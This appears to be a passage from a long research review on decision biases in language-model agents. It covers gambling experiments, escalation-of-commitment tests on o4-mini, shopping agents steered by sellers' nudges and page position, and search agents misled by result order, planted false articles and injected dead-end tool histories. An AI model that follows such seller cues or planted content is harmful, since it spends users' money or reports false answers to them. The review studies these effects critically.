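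Across the six models, the bankruptcy rate was about 19% without the instruction to set a target and 36% with it. Telling the model to maximise its reward made almost no difference. With the target instruction, models also chose the riskiest gamble more often, up from 26–32% of choices to 38–42%. The target instruction had little effect on bankruptcy in the two models with downloadable parameters, Llama (7.0% to 10.8%) and Gemma (10.6% to 10.9%). In the other four, it raised the bankruptcy rate by an average of 24.5 percentage points.

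Many of the GPT models' replies hit the length limit before stating a decision, so the researchers' program used the last option mentioned as the decision. This affects the GPT figures for risky choices most. Claude's and Gemini's replies were complete, and in those models the target instruction alone raised the bankruptcy rate from 34.2% to 52.8%.

Taking more risk can be a sensible way to reach a target in a losing game. A player with $100 who wants $156 has a 50% chance of reaching it with a single $70 bet on the first gamble. Betting $10 at a time on the same gamble gives less than a 25% chance, because the average loss adds up over many rounds. A model trying to reach its target would therefore go bankrupt more often, even with no loss of self-control. The mistake would be choosing a target above $100 at all, and prompting the model for a target encouraged that.

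This doesn't explain why the models moved their targets. Lee and colleagues counted only targets that a model stated outright, and found that models raised them in 25% to 37% of games with the instruction. They also did a stricter count, which included only increases made after the balance had reached the earlier target, because a model that raises its target at that point is no longer using it as a reason to quit. These increases were also more common with the instruction in all four of the models that the instruction affected most.

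In the fixed version of the investment game, every bet was the maximum, so the free and fixed versions can again be compared with equal maximum bets. Free bets tended to prolong the game without sharply raising the bankruptcy rate. The large effect of free betting may therefore depend on the slot machine, or on how the prompt describes it.

### Instructions and examples in the prompt

Models might bet badly because they don't know the odds. Only a quarter of the slot machine prompts stated both the payout and the chance of winning. In four models, the researchers compared prompts that had three additions each and let the model choose how much to bet. The models went bankrupt in 27.7% of games when the additions included both facts and 35.9% when at least one was missing, so knowing the odds seems to help a little.

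Telling five of the models explicitly that the game had a negative expected value, and that stopping immediately was the best choice by expected value, helped more. The average gap in bankruptcy rates between free and fixed bets fell from 22.0 to 8.2 percentage points. Gemma's gap disappeared and Gemini's shrank to 2 points, but Llama still went bankrupt in 47% of games with free bets, down from 82%. The effect was larger than the one Bini and colleagues got by asking models to think like rational investors, perhaps because the gambling prompt included the answer.

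Lee and colleagues also tested whether models copy bad gambling. They put a worked example of a game into the prompt, in which the player either bet cautiously or kept raising the bet. They compared the two examples in three of the models, with fixed and free bets, for six comparisons in total. The escalating example significantly raised bankruptcy in only one of them, from 21% to 52% for Gemini with free bets. Llama with free bets went bankrupt in 82% of games after the escalating example and 81.5% after the cautious one. The Gemini result is uncertain because both examples contained a payout error that made escalation look somewhat more profitable.

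The researchers conclude that imitation explains little of the gap between free and fixed betting, but their result covers only imitation of an example in the prompt. Similarly, Weerasekara and colleagues found that a user's biased remark rarely makes a model adopt the same bias. Neither result tests whether models inherit biases from their training text, because a model that had already learned to chase losses from thousands of stories about gamblers could do so without another example. Llama's rate of 82% also left little room for an example to have an effect.

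The models' written reasoning is suggestive but hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Haiku described three losses in a row as a possible "cold streak", a common human mistake about independent events. In five of the six models, phrases about recovering losses, such as "win back" and "recover", were more common when the model could choose how much to bet. However, these phrases can appear in warnings as well as plans. In one response that Lee and colleagues list as an example of loss recovery, GPT-4.1 mini mentioned the temptation to raise its bet but added that doing so could use up its money.

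The plain prompt begins with the statement that the model is playing a slot machine at a casino. A model trained to continue text might do what gamblers typically do in such a scene. Lee and colleagues had no human players for comparison, so it is also unknown whether people would go bankrupt more or less often than the models in the same game.

### Inside two of the models

Llama and Gemma have downloadable parameters, so the researchers could examine their internal activity at the moment of each bet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many features. They wanted to predict the share of its balance the model would bet, so they first removed the variation that the balance and round number could predict, then used 200 features to predict the rest. On the slot machine, the features accounted for about 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma and 11% in Llama,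 so they carry some information about bet size but don't predict individual bets well.

The researchers then tried to change the bets. They calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between rounds with unusually large bets for its situation and rounds with unusually small ones. Adding this difference to the model's activity raised its bets more than random changes of the same size did. Removing it lowered the average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance in Gemma and from 21.1% to 15.9% in Llama. In Gemma, adding it raised bets slightly more after a loss than after a win.

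The researchers found internal activity that influences the size of a bet. The results do not show that this activity is a form of loss chasing, since a sensible gambler would also need some internal state that determines how much to bet. The activity is not clearly a general taste for risk either. The researchers tested whether differences calculated in one game would change behaviour in others. In Gemma, seven of ten effects matched their predictions, one fewer than the pass mark they had set in advance, and the transfer was weaker in Llama.

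A direction calculated from the 200 features did not change the bets in either model. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model represents risk in one way and sets its bet in another. But a similar direction did change the bets when they fitted it to Gemma's raw activity, without the autoencoder, so the first direction may have failed because of the autoencoder.

### Staw's investment experiment

A company's past losses can help predict its future, unlike past losses on a slot machine, so it is harder to say when continuing to invest in a company is a mistake.

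The management researcher Barry Staw ran the best-known experiment on this question in 1976. Business students played an executive at a struggling company and gave $10 million to one of its two divisions. They then learned how both divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the divisions. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, report that students who had made the first choice themselves gave their original division 64.8% of the new money if it had done badly and 46.0% if it had done well. Students who had not made the first choice showed less of this pattern. Staw called the pattern escalation of commitment, and Malberg and colleagues base their escalation test on his later work.

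Armstrong and colleagues point out that Staw's participants did not have enough information to work out the best investment, and that a reasonable person could have backed either division. The experiment shows that people treated the two outcomes differently, but not that they chose wrongly. Continuing to invest may also be bad for the company but good for a manager whose career would suffer if they admitted failure.

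The cause of the human result is also uncertain. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argue in *Preference-based escalation* that people usually choose a division because they prefer it, and may continue to prefer it. Many participants who inherit someone else's choice would have chosen differently. The gap between the two groups could therefore reflect their preferences rather than a need to justify a past decision.

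Later attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. Armstrong and colleagues moved the decision to advertising and product design and found little sign of escalation among 365 students. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), translated Staw's original materials into Polish and tested another 365 people. These participants gave more money to the division that had done better, regardless of who had chosen it first. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings.

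### The same case given to o4-mini

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials across four versions of the experiment on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The first version followed Staw's design, with 500 trials for each combination of responsibility and outcome. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment. The human figures are Staw's percentages converted to dollars.

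| Who made the first investment | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor of o4-mini's character | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |
| Staw's participants | $12.96 million | $9.20 million |

Unlike Staw's participants, the model moved its money to the division that was doing better. It supported a failing division slightly less when it was responsible for the first choice, whereas escalation would have increased its support.

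Part of that small difference may come from the prompt. Staw had participants write their names on each page to make them feel responsible. Barkett and colleagues instead told the model that senior managers were watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement, which is a good reason to abandon a failing division.

In a second version, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. It never supported a plan to reinvest when the division had done badly, but it supported reinvestment only 5.6% of the time when the division had done well. Its refusals therefore do not show that it was responding sensibly to failure.

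Barkett and colleagues interpret their results as challenging the assumption that models automatically inherit every human bias. The first version is weak evidence for that challenge. If Białek and colleagues' participants are typical, people also favour the better division, and a model that had learned from people would do the same. The prompts also kept Staw's dollar amounts and his dates of 1967 and 1972, so o4-mini may have recognised a famous experiment about the danger of investing more in a failing project. And because o4-mini is a reasoning model, its later training could have corrected a habit learned in pretraining. Giving a base model a new case would test the inheritance claim better.

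### Two models deciding together

In the third version, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before allocating the money. In all 500 trials, the models' side had previously chosen a division that then did badly. Barkett and colleagues classed 99.2% of the decisions as escalation when the prompt described the two as equals who would decide jointly, and 46.2% when one was the vice-president and the other only an adviser.

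Both rates are surprising given how the model behaved alone. In the matching condition of the first version, it never gave the failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million, so its escalation rate was zero if escalation means giving that division more than half.

However, the size of the effect is hard to check. The published average share of money going to consumer products is 0.462 for the hierarchy and 0.992 for the equals, the same numbers as the escalation rates. Since the groups were nearly equal in size, the overall average should be about 0.73, but the published figure is 0.487. At least one of these averages must be wrong, so each group's actual allocations are unclear.

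If the result holds, it may be because copies with equal authority tend to agree. Once one copy proposes reinvesting, the other may build on that proposal instead of returning to the financial data, while a vice-president with sole authority can ignore the adviser. Barkett and colleagues did not test this explanation. Having one copy open with a proposal to switch divisions would show whether the pair favors its earlier investment or whichever option is proposed first.

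### A manager with stock in the failing division

The fourth version produced the strongest sign of escalation in a model deciding alone. The prompt cast o4-mini as a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than 20 years. That division was declining while its rival was gaining. The vice-president owned stock options tied to the failing division, feared for their reputation and job, was going through a divorce and had a child's university fees to pay. The model was asked to divide $50 million between the divisions. It gave the failing one 68.95% on average, and at least 60% in nearly all 2,000 trials.

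At least a quarter of the 2,000 trials gave exactly 64.61%, and at least another quarter gave exactly 83.60%. The trials are therefore closer to many repetitions of a few answers than to the decisions of 2,000 different managers.

The stock options make it much harder to interpret the result as a bias. If the character gains when the failing division recovers, putting money into it may be in the character's interest, even if it is bad for the company. The decision could then reflect a conflict of interest, without any effect from past spending. Barkett and colleagues did not test a version without the stock options or one that tied the options to the other division.

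The model may also have been playing a role. The prompt described a person whose identity was tied to the division, and asked for a decision by a leader facing sunk costs and concerned about reputation. A novelist given that description would probably have the character hold on to the division, but wouldn't make the same mistake with their own money. A language model can likewise produce a biased decision by correctly predicting what such a person would do. Such a decision is weak evidence of how the model allocates money when it has no character to play.

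The model had also made no earlier investment itself. Its 20 years of support for the division were only a sentence in the prompt, and it made a single decision. In the first version, o4-mini did make the initial investment, and it withdrew most of the money after that investment failed.

A few changes to the script could separate these explanations. If the model is acting out of self-interest, tying the stock options to the healthy division should shift the money there. If the model still favoured the failing division, the researchers could remove the character and ask, in a separate call, how the company should divide the $50 million. A model that was only playing the character should then recommend the healthy division, but a model with a real attachment to past investments should not, provided it made those investments in earlier rounds.

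Role-play would still depend on human text, from which the model learned how proud and frightened executives behave, but the model would not have adopted that behavior as its usual way of deciding. The company loses the same money either way, but the remedy differs. If role-play is the cause, a developer can remove the persona and its personal stakes from the agent's instructions. If the agent favors its own past investments even without a persona, that change will not help, and someone else may have to decide when it should stop investing.

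## Shopping agents and the cues that steer them

In the betting and investing experiments, the pressure to choose badly came from the agent's own losses or from its instructions. An agent that shops for someone also reads text written by sellers, who want it to choose their products. Online shops have long used nudges on people, which are cues that steer a choice without removing any option, such as a "best seller" label. If models learned about shopping from human text, the cues that work on people might also work on agents.

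### A system that rewrites web pages

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built ABxLab, a system that fetches each web page an agent opens, changes selected parts and passes the altered version to the agent. Researchers can therefore add a line of text to a product page, or change the price, and leave everything else the same.

The agents worked in an online shop built for testing. Each trial began with two product pages open in separate tabs and an instruction to add the best product to the cart. The agent could click, scroll and switch tabs, and it wrote its reasoning and some notes before each action. The trial ended when the agent added a product to the cart or had taken ten actions.

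Both products in a pair came from the same category. Their customer ratings, on a scale of 0 to 100%, differed by at most 10 points, and the more expensive product cost at most 50% more than the other. The researchers left out multipacks and any product whose title included a phrase like "top-rated". They wrote ten nudges, two of each kind, which ABxLab inserted below the product title.

| Kind of nudge | Content of the two versions |
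|---|---|
| Authority | Leading experts recommend it; it is the top pick of the review site Wirecutter |
| Social proof | It is a best seller; more than 50,000 customers have bought it |
| Scarcity | It is available only for the next hour; it is a limited edition |
| Negative framing | A newer version exists; buyers cannot return it |
| Incentive | It ships free; buyers get a second one free |

Combining 50 product pairs, ten nudges and three conditions (no nudge, a nudge on the first product, a nudge on the second) gave 1,500 different trials. The researchers ran these on 17 models, then repeated them with more closely matched products. They ran more than 80,000 trials in total, including smaller follow-up experiments. Thirty people also made 50 choices each, which covered the original 1,500 trials once.

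### People and models on the same products

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability of choosing a product. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect. For the negative nudges, the researchers counted a warning on one product as a nudge towards the other.

| | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9* |
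| GPT-5 | 16.7* | 61.8* | 24.5* | 13.4* |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6* | 15.2* | 7.7* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7* | 32.5* | 37.2* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8* | 33.8* | 31.2* |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8* | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

People and models differ most in how they respond to ratings. A higher rating added between 20 and 82 points in 15 of the 17 models, compared with 5 points in people. GPT-4.1 Nano mostly bought whatever it saw first.

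In Cherep and colleagues' results for the original pairs, nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than people did on average, including o3 at 7.7 points and Llama 4 Maverick at 1.4. These results do not support their conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured.

The small average effects in humans may also hide strong individual reactions, since people who always bought the cheaper product would cancel out people who always bought the more expensive one. Running one model many times is more like testing one shopper repeatedly. The comparison is therefore good evidence that letting one model do the shopping would make purchases more uniform, but weaker evidence that the model is more easily swayed than any particular person.

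### Why matching matters

If an agent always picks the higher-rated product, its measured response to nudges will be close to zero, even if it would follow any nudge when the ratings are equal. The researchers therefore selected new pairs with identical ratings, then used ABxLab to give both products in each pair the same price.

| Effect of a nudge, in percentage points | Original pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
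|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |

The effect of price also grew when the ratings were equal. A lower price then added 75.5 points for GPT-5, up from 24.5, and 93.2 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Many of the models seem to have used ratings first, then price, and nudges only when neither decided the choice.

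When both pages showed the same price, no model significantly preferred the product that had originally been cheaper. The agents must therefore have been responding to the displayed price rather than to some other feature of the cheaper products.

The people in the study saw only the original pairs, so there is no human figure to compare with Claude Sonnet 4's 55.9 points. People might also follow a "best seller" label when two products have the same rating and price.

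### When following a cue is sensible

The agents in these trials were told to buy the best product, with no mention of what the user wanted. Given that instruction, it is reasonable to choose the cheaper of two equally rated products, or the higher-rated of two similarly priced ones, although Cherep and colleagues cite research showing that customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality. A strong response to price or ratings is therefore not a bias in itself.

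The agents' choices shifted once one product was clearly cheaper, but further price cuts had little additional effect. This is a better sign of a fault, because a shopper who weighs price against quality should be more willing to give up some quality to save $50 than to save $2.

Some of the nudges also contained facts about the offer, such as free shipping, which saves money, or a ban on returns, which adds risk. With ratings and prices matched, offering a second item free moved choices by 58 points for consumables such as cheese and cookies, and by 49 points for durable goods such as mirrors and cameras. Most people value a second mirror less than a second packet of cookies, but getting one free is rarely a reason to avoid the offer.

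The researchers next added the user's view of expert recommendations to the prompts for six of the models. When the user did not trust such recommendations, nudges had almost no effect. When the user valued them highly, the agents followed nudges almost every time, and price and ratings had little influence on their choices. The agents can evidently disregard a nudge, and much of their susceptibility comes from a lack of instructions about what to look for.

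This is only partly reassuring, because the helpful instruction specified the kind of influence to distrust, which a user would have to anticipate. Each stated preference also had a nearly all-or-nothing effect. When told that the user was on a tight budget, the agents let price override the other features, whereas a person with little money might still pay a few cents more for a much better product.

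### How much more would the agent pay?

When two products are equally good, following a label costs the user nothing. The cost appears only if the agent would still choose the labelled product at a higher price. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this directly. They showed models two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one of them, and raised its price in steps. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses that product when it costs a fraction g more than the other, the sentence's price-equivalent is:

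PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2

The following results are for GPT-4o choosing between headphones.

| Sentence on the product | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral factual statement | about 100% | 2.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| Best-selling model, with over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | 72% | 22.3% |

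Trials at equal prices don't measure how much extra an agent would pay because of a cue. The neutral statement and the best-seller claim appear equally powerful in such trials, but GPT-4o ignored the neutral statement to save about 2% and would have paid about $17 extra on a $130 pair of headphones for the best-seller claim. The matched trials in ABxLab have the same limitation. An effect of 55.9 points could come from an agent that would pay hardly anything extra for a labelled product, or from one that would pay a fifth more.

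The last row shows the clearest mistake. In that test, the other product came with the sentence "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which gives the same information. GPT-4o would have paid 22.3% more because of the wording alone, a framing effect like the one in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. But Llama-3.3-70B showed no preference between the two wordings, and GPT-4o's choices did not depend on whether a figure appeared as a percentage or a fraction.

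GPT-4o responded more sensibly to expert recommendations. It would pay 21.6% more for a coffee machine recommended by relevant experts, but only 1.9% more for one recommended by "audio experts". A buyer who treats a recommendation as evidence should behave this way, although the model couldn't check whether the recommendation was true.

Price-equivalents are hard to compare across models because they also depend on how strongly price affects each model's choices. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some labelled products at more than twice the price of the alternative, but it often bought the more expensive of two identical products even when neither had a label.

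### A game with a known best answer

Shopping choices can rarely be checked against a correct answer. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, avoided this problem by using a game that psychologists had already given to people. The player sees a table of prizes and baskets. Each prize is worth a stated number of points, but the number of each prize in each basket is hidden. The player can reveal these numbers one at a time, usually for 2 points each, and then chooses a basket.

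One nudge offered the player the basket with the most prizes as a default. This was good advice on average, but not always, because some prizes were worth more than others. Another nudge suggested a random basket and revealed its largest number for free. A player who always took this suggestion would gain little.

GPT-4o's results appear in an earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025). When a default was available, GPT-4o chose it every time, and its average score rose from 163 to 180 points. People chose the default 88% of the time and improved from 161 to 175. When a random suggestion appeared at the start of a game, GPT-4o took it 64% of the time and people 37%. GPT-4o averaged 171 points without suggestions, but no model averaged more than 159 with them. People's average stayed at about 171.

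GPT-4o followed cues readily, so it earned more than people in one version of the game and less in the other. An evaluation based only on the scores with a default would have missed the problem. GPT-4o accepts cues without checking how good they are, which is harmless as long as the cues are good.

In the 2026 results, the stronger reasoning models o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did better, following defaults and suggestions about as often as people. But with reasoning set to its minimum, GPT-5 accepted defaults 99% of the time. Raising the setting one step reduced this but made the games with defaults nearly 30 times as expensive to run. Companies that limit reasoning to save money may therefore end up with agents that are easier to steer.

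### Position on the page

Order effects are harder to justify than a response to ratings or recommendations. ABxLab randomised which product the agent saw first, so the order gave no information about quality. With ratings and prices matched, being seen second added 47.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, while being seen first added 92.7 points for GPT-4.1 Nano. The effects for GPT-5 and o3 were about 5 points or less and not statistically significant.

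When two products are equally attractive, choosing by the order in which they are listed is no worse for a single user than choosing at random. But shops decide the order and can sell the best positions, so if thousands of agents broke ties this way, a shop could direct their purchases.

Position also matters when the products differ. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave agents a screenshot of a simulated shop with eight products in two rows of four. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. From the agents' choices they estimated a score U for each product, which adds up the effects of all these features. The probability that an agent chooses product j is then:

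P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

The table below applies their estimates to eight identical products. If position did not matter, each would have a share of 12.5%.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |
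| Bottom row, fourth | 5% | 4% | 12% |

The same estimates show how much a position is worth in money. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product to the top row adds 1.224 to its score, and multiplying its price by r subtracts 1.623 × ln(r). The two cancel when r is exp(1.224 / 1.623), or about 2.1. A seller moved to the top row could therefore charge roughly twice as much without losing sales. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top row is worth only about 17% of the price.

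Buecheler and colleagues found that the first position was worth much less when two products were shown side by side, at most 3.2% in the price-sensitive models. One untested explanation is that a price difference may be hard to miss between two nearly identical products, while position on a crowded page may affect which products the agent considers at all.

Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, but this made little difference. The effects also remained when the agents received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so image processing does not explain the effects.

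Agents in the simulated shop also made errors that preferences can't explain. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. Agents that respond strongly to ratings on average can still miss a small advantage.

### Tests of 2026 models

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents bought groceries for a meal with friends, choosing between two products in each of six categories. One version of the shop preselected one product in each category. Another labeled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers ran every model with reasoning off and with reasoning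 set to high, for a total of 21,600 choices.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Chose the product with the satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Without a nudge, the corresponding figure was about 50%. Both nudges affected all six models, and Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly than the people in the experiment they adapted. The effect of reasoning varied between models. High reasoning reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of preselected products from 84% to 48%, about chance, but raised GPT-5.4-mini's choice of labelled products from 91% to 99%.

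The researchers conclude that reasoning changes which cues sway the agents but does not stop them from being swayed. This change could also be read more favourably. A preselected box is not evidence of quality, whereas a customer satisfaction label is if it is true, so an agent that thinks carefully should give less weight to the box and more to the label. It is still worrying that the agents had no way to verify the label and that reasoning did not make them more doubtful of it.

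In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same experiment on three decision models, a new type of model that picks from a list of options without generating text. The models kept the preselected product at least 97.5% of the time and chose the labelled one 75% to 96% of the time. This fits the idea that accepting a default requires little processing, although the task and software differed slightly, so the results aren't exactly comparable with those of the other agents.

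Nobody seems to have published such tests on the GPT-6 models. The agents in the grocery experiments also had little reason to prefer one product over the other, as in the matched trials in ABxLab, so the results do not show how much the newer agents would overpay.

### Where the susceptibility comes from

Cherep and colleagues argue that cues sway agents in the same direction as people, even though agents lack the limits of memory and attention that psychologists use to explain human biases. They infer that the agents' biases more likely come from training data, reward signals and similar sources.

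The agents' attention was also limited, which weakens this argument. ABxLab gave them only the part of the page that would fit on a screen, with the nudge just below the title. They could scroll for more, but most decided quickly instead. Some of the effect may therefore come from relying on a few prominent facts, which is close to the usual explanation for the effect in people.

When a cue moves agents and people in the same direction, the similarity is also weak evidence of an inherited bias if the response is sensible. Almost any competent shopper prefers lower prices and better ratings. The Wirecutter line was the most effective of the ten nudges, and a model could have learned to trust that site from accurate accounts of how it tests products. Its response would then depend on human text without reproducing a human error.

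Cues that carry little information about quality are better tests of inheritance, and the models' responses to them are less like people's. Scarcity is a standard sales technique, but Buecheler and colleagues found that it was worth no more than 2% of the price in any model they could assess, and Claude Sonnet chose the scarce product only 19% of the time at equal prices. In the simulated shop, scarcity labels had no clear effect on two models and made the third less likely to choose the labelled product. Preferred positions differed between models and could change even when the shop stayed the same. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. These preferences would probably vary less if they came from a habit that most human writers share.

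Training on human feedback is another possible cause. Such training can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users, and in 2025 Cherep and colleagues suggested that nudges might work through it. Their 2026 paper distinguishes the effect of nudges from sycophancy more carefully, because a nudge comes from the page and not from the user. A model trained to be obliging might still treat a seller's "Buy now!" almost as an instruction.

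None of these experiments compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, so they cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. They could fairly easily be extended to separate trust from compliance. For example, ABxLab could attribute the top pick to an invented review site that appears in no training text. If agents followed it as readily as Wirecutter, they would be responding to the form of a recommendation. If they mostly ignored it, the original effect would come more from what they had learned about Wirecutter.

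## Agents that search for evidence: first results, dead ends and wrong hypotheses

Unlike a shopping agent, which is usually shown the products, a research agent must first find its evidence. An early search result, a failed line of work or a guess from the user can therefore affect both what it looks at and what it concludes. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied these three influences as counterparts of anchoring, the sunk cost bias and confirmation bias.

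The researchers generated 1,000 fictional worlds, each a collection of 19 to 29 very short documents. A program made up the names, dates and relationships, so no model could have learned the answers in training, and the researchers knew which answer each document supported. The three main tests used 200 worlds each, and variations on the anchoring test used the other 400.

In one world, the question is "Who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003?" Three documents give the correct answer, Ines Ashdown, two give a wrong answer, Maren Morrow, and the other 15 are irrelevant. The agent could run a keyword search, which returned the titles and nine-word previews of up to three documents, or open one document in full. Each search or opened document counted as a call. The agent could make up to 3 calls in the anchoring test, 12 in the sunk cost test and 8 in the confirmation test before it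 had to answer.

The ten models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and the Chinese models Qwen3-Next, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5. Each comparison changed only the agent's starting point and kept the world, the question and the call limit the same. A model from a different family graded each answer as correct, incorrect or no choice. Fable 5 often returned an empty answer, so its results are uncertain or missing.

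Nobody gave these tasks to people, and the study included no base models, so it cannot show whether the errors come from human text.

### The misleading document first

For the anchoring test, the researchers fixed the first page of results to contain one document naming Morrow, one naming Ashdown and one irrelevant document. In one version the Morrow document came first and the Ashdown document second, and in the other they swapped places. The anchoring effect is the share of trials in which the agent gave the wrong name in the first version, minus the share in the second.

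The effect was between 7.6 and 66 percentage points in nine of the models. Fable 5's effect was 9.6 points, but so many of its answers were missing that the true effect could have been in either direction. The researchers also ran a version without tools, in which the prompt contained all five relevant documents in full, with one of the two kinds first. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Effect of order while searching (pp) | Effect with all evidence supplied (pp) | No choice while searching |
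|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

GLM-5 looks the least affected because it mostly declined to answer. When the misleading document came first, it made a choice in about 9% of trials, and nearly all of those choices were wrong.

When given all the evidence, nine of the ten models showed no detectable effect of order; Qwen3-Next was the exception. Xiao and Yu stop short of concluding that searching makes agents vulnerable to order, because the two versions differ in several other ways. An agent that searches once and opens both relevant documents has used its three calls and has one document on each side, whereas the full set favours Ashdown by three to two. Reading the supplied documents uses no calls. The researchers also shuffled the remaining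 documents separately for each order, so more than the first position changed.

The models also rarely gave the wrong name in the version without tools, which left few errors for document order to affect. GLM-5 often declined to choose instead, in 140 of 200 trials with the misleading document first and 127 with the correct one first. A cleaner test would put the same three first-page documents in the prompt in full, in both orders, and give the agent no tools.

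The balance of evidence also affects how serious the error is. An agent that has seen one document for each name has no good reason to prefer either, so declining is sensible, and choosing the first name breaks the tie. Agents break ties by order elsewhere too. Some of the shopping agents favoured particular positions on a page, and in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. Trusting the top result may be a reasonable habit on the real web, where search engines try to rank better pages higher, and the agents had no way to detect that rank was uninformative here.

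That defence works less well for agents that skipped the other document. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the correct one in 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong name in those 58. In the other 142, it gave the wrong name 43% of the time. MiniMax opened the correct document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong name in 66% of them. Opus 5's main problem therefore seems to be stopping too early, and MiniMax's how it weighs what it has read. But the agents chose whether to open the correct document, so the trials in which they did may differ in other ways from those in which they didn't.

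The size of the effect also depended on details of the software. In two earlier versions, which had slightly different rules for counting calls and building the first page, the effect for Opus 5 was 7 points in one and 36 in the other.

A false search result misled GPT-5 even when the model could make far more than three tool calls. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) allowed up to 100 rounds of tool use in invented worlds with thousands of articles. They put one false article, written for the question and full of made-up studies and statistics, at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the true articles were still available. It made about as many tool calls with the false article (6.6 on average) as without it (6.5), so it hardly used the extra allowance to check.

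This experiment added an article instead of reordering the same ones, so it measures the combined effect of a convincing falsehood and its top position. Putting the same article tenth would separate the two. Shah and Ozgur also tested a small number of people on one of the worlds, using the same search tool. The participants' accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. They knew the world was invented, which may have made them more careful, but the gap between them and the models is large enough to suggest that the models were not simply reproducing a human weakness.

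### After a dead end

The sunk cost test used questions that take several steps to answer. In one, the agent has to find the organisation founded by the curator of an event called the Norwick Trials. The route to the answer goes through four documents, from the event to a delegation, then to its leader, Dagny Hollman, and then to Cobalt Laboratories, which she founded. A second route starts with the organising committee and leads through Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics, a company unrelated to the answer.

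Before the agent began, the researchers filled its history with up to ten invented searches along the second route, in the same format as its own tool calls, then told it to continue. The invented searches did not count towards its 12 calls. The researchers recorded a switch if at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the useful route.

A long history might make an agent less flexible whatever it contains. The researchers therefore compared the ten dead-end steps with ten neutral steps of about the same length, built from irrelevant documents in the same world. If p₀ is the share of trials in which the agent switched with no history, pₙ the share after neutral work and p_d the share after dead-end work, the total drop splits into two parts:

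p₀ − p_d = (p₀ − pₙ) + (pₙ − p_d)

The first part is the effect of having any long history, and the second is the additional effect of the dead end. For Qwen3-Next, the shares were 100%, 87% and 23.5%:

100 − 23.5 = (100 − 87) + (87 − 23.5) = 13 + 63.5 = 76.5

About five sixths of the drop therefore came from what the history contained. No other model was affected nearly as much. The additional effect was 17.4 points for GLM-5, 15.0 for Opus 5, and between 3.6 and 8.0 for the two GPT models and the three other Claude models tested. MiniMax showed no effect. Fable 5 was not tested because its safety filter rejected the invented tool calls.

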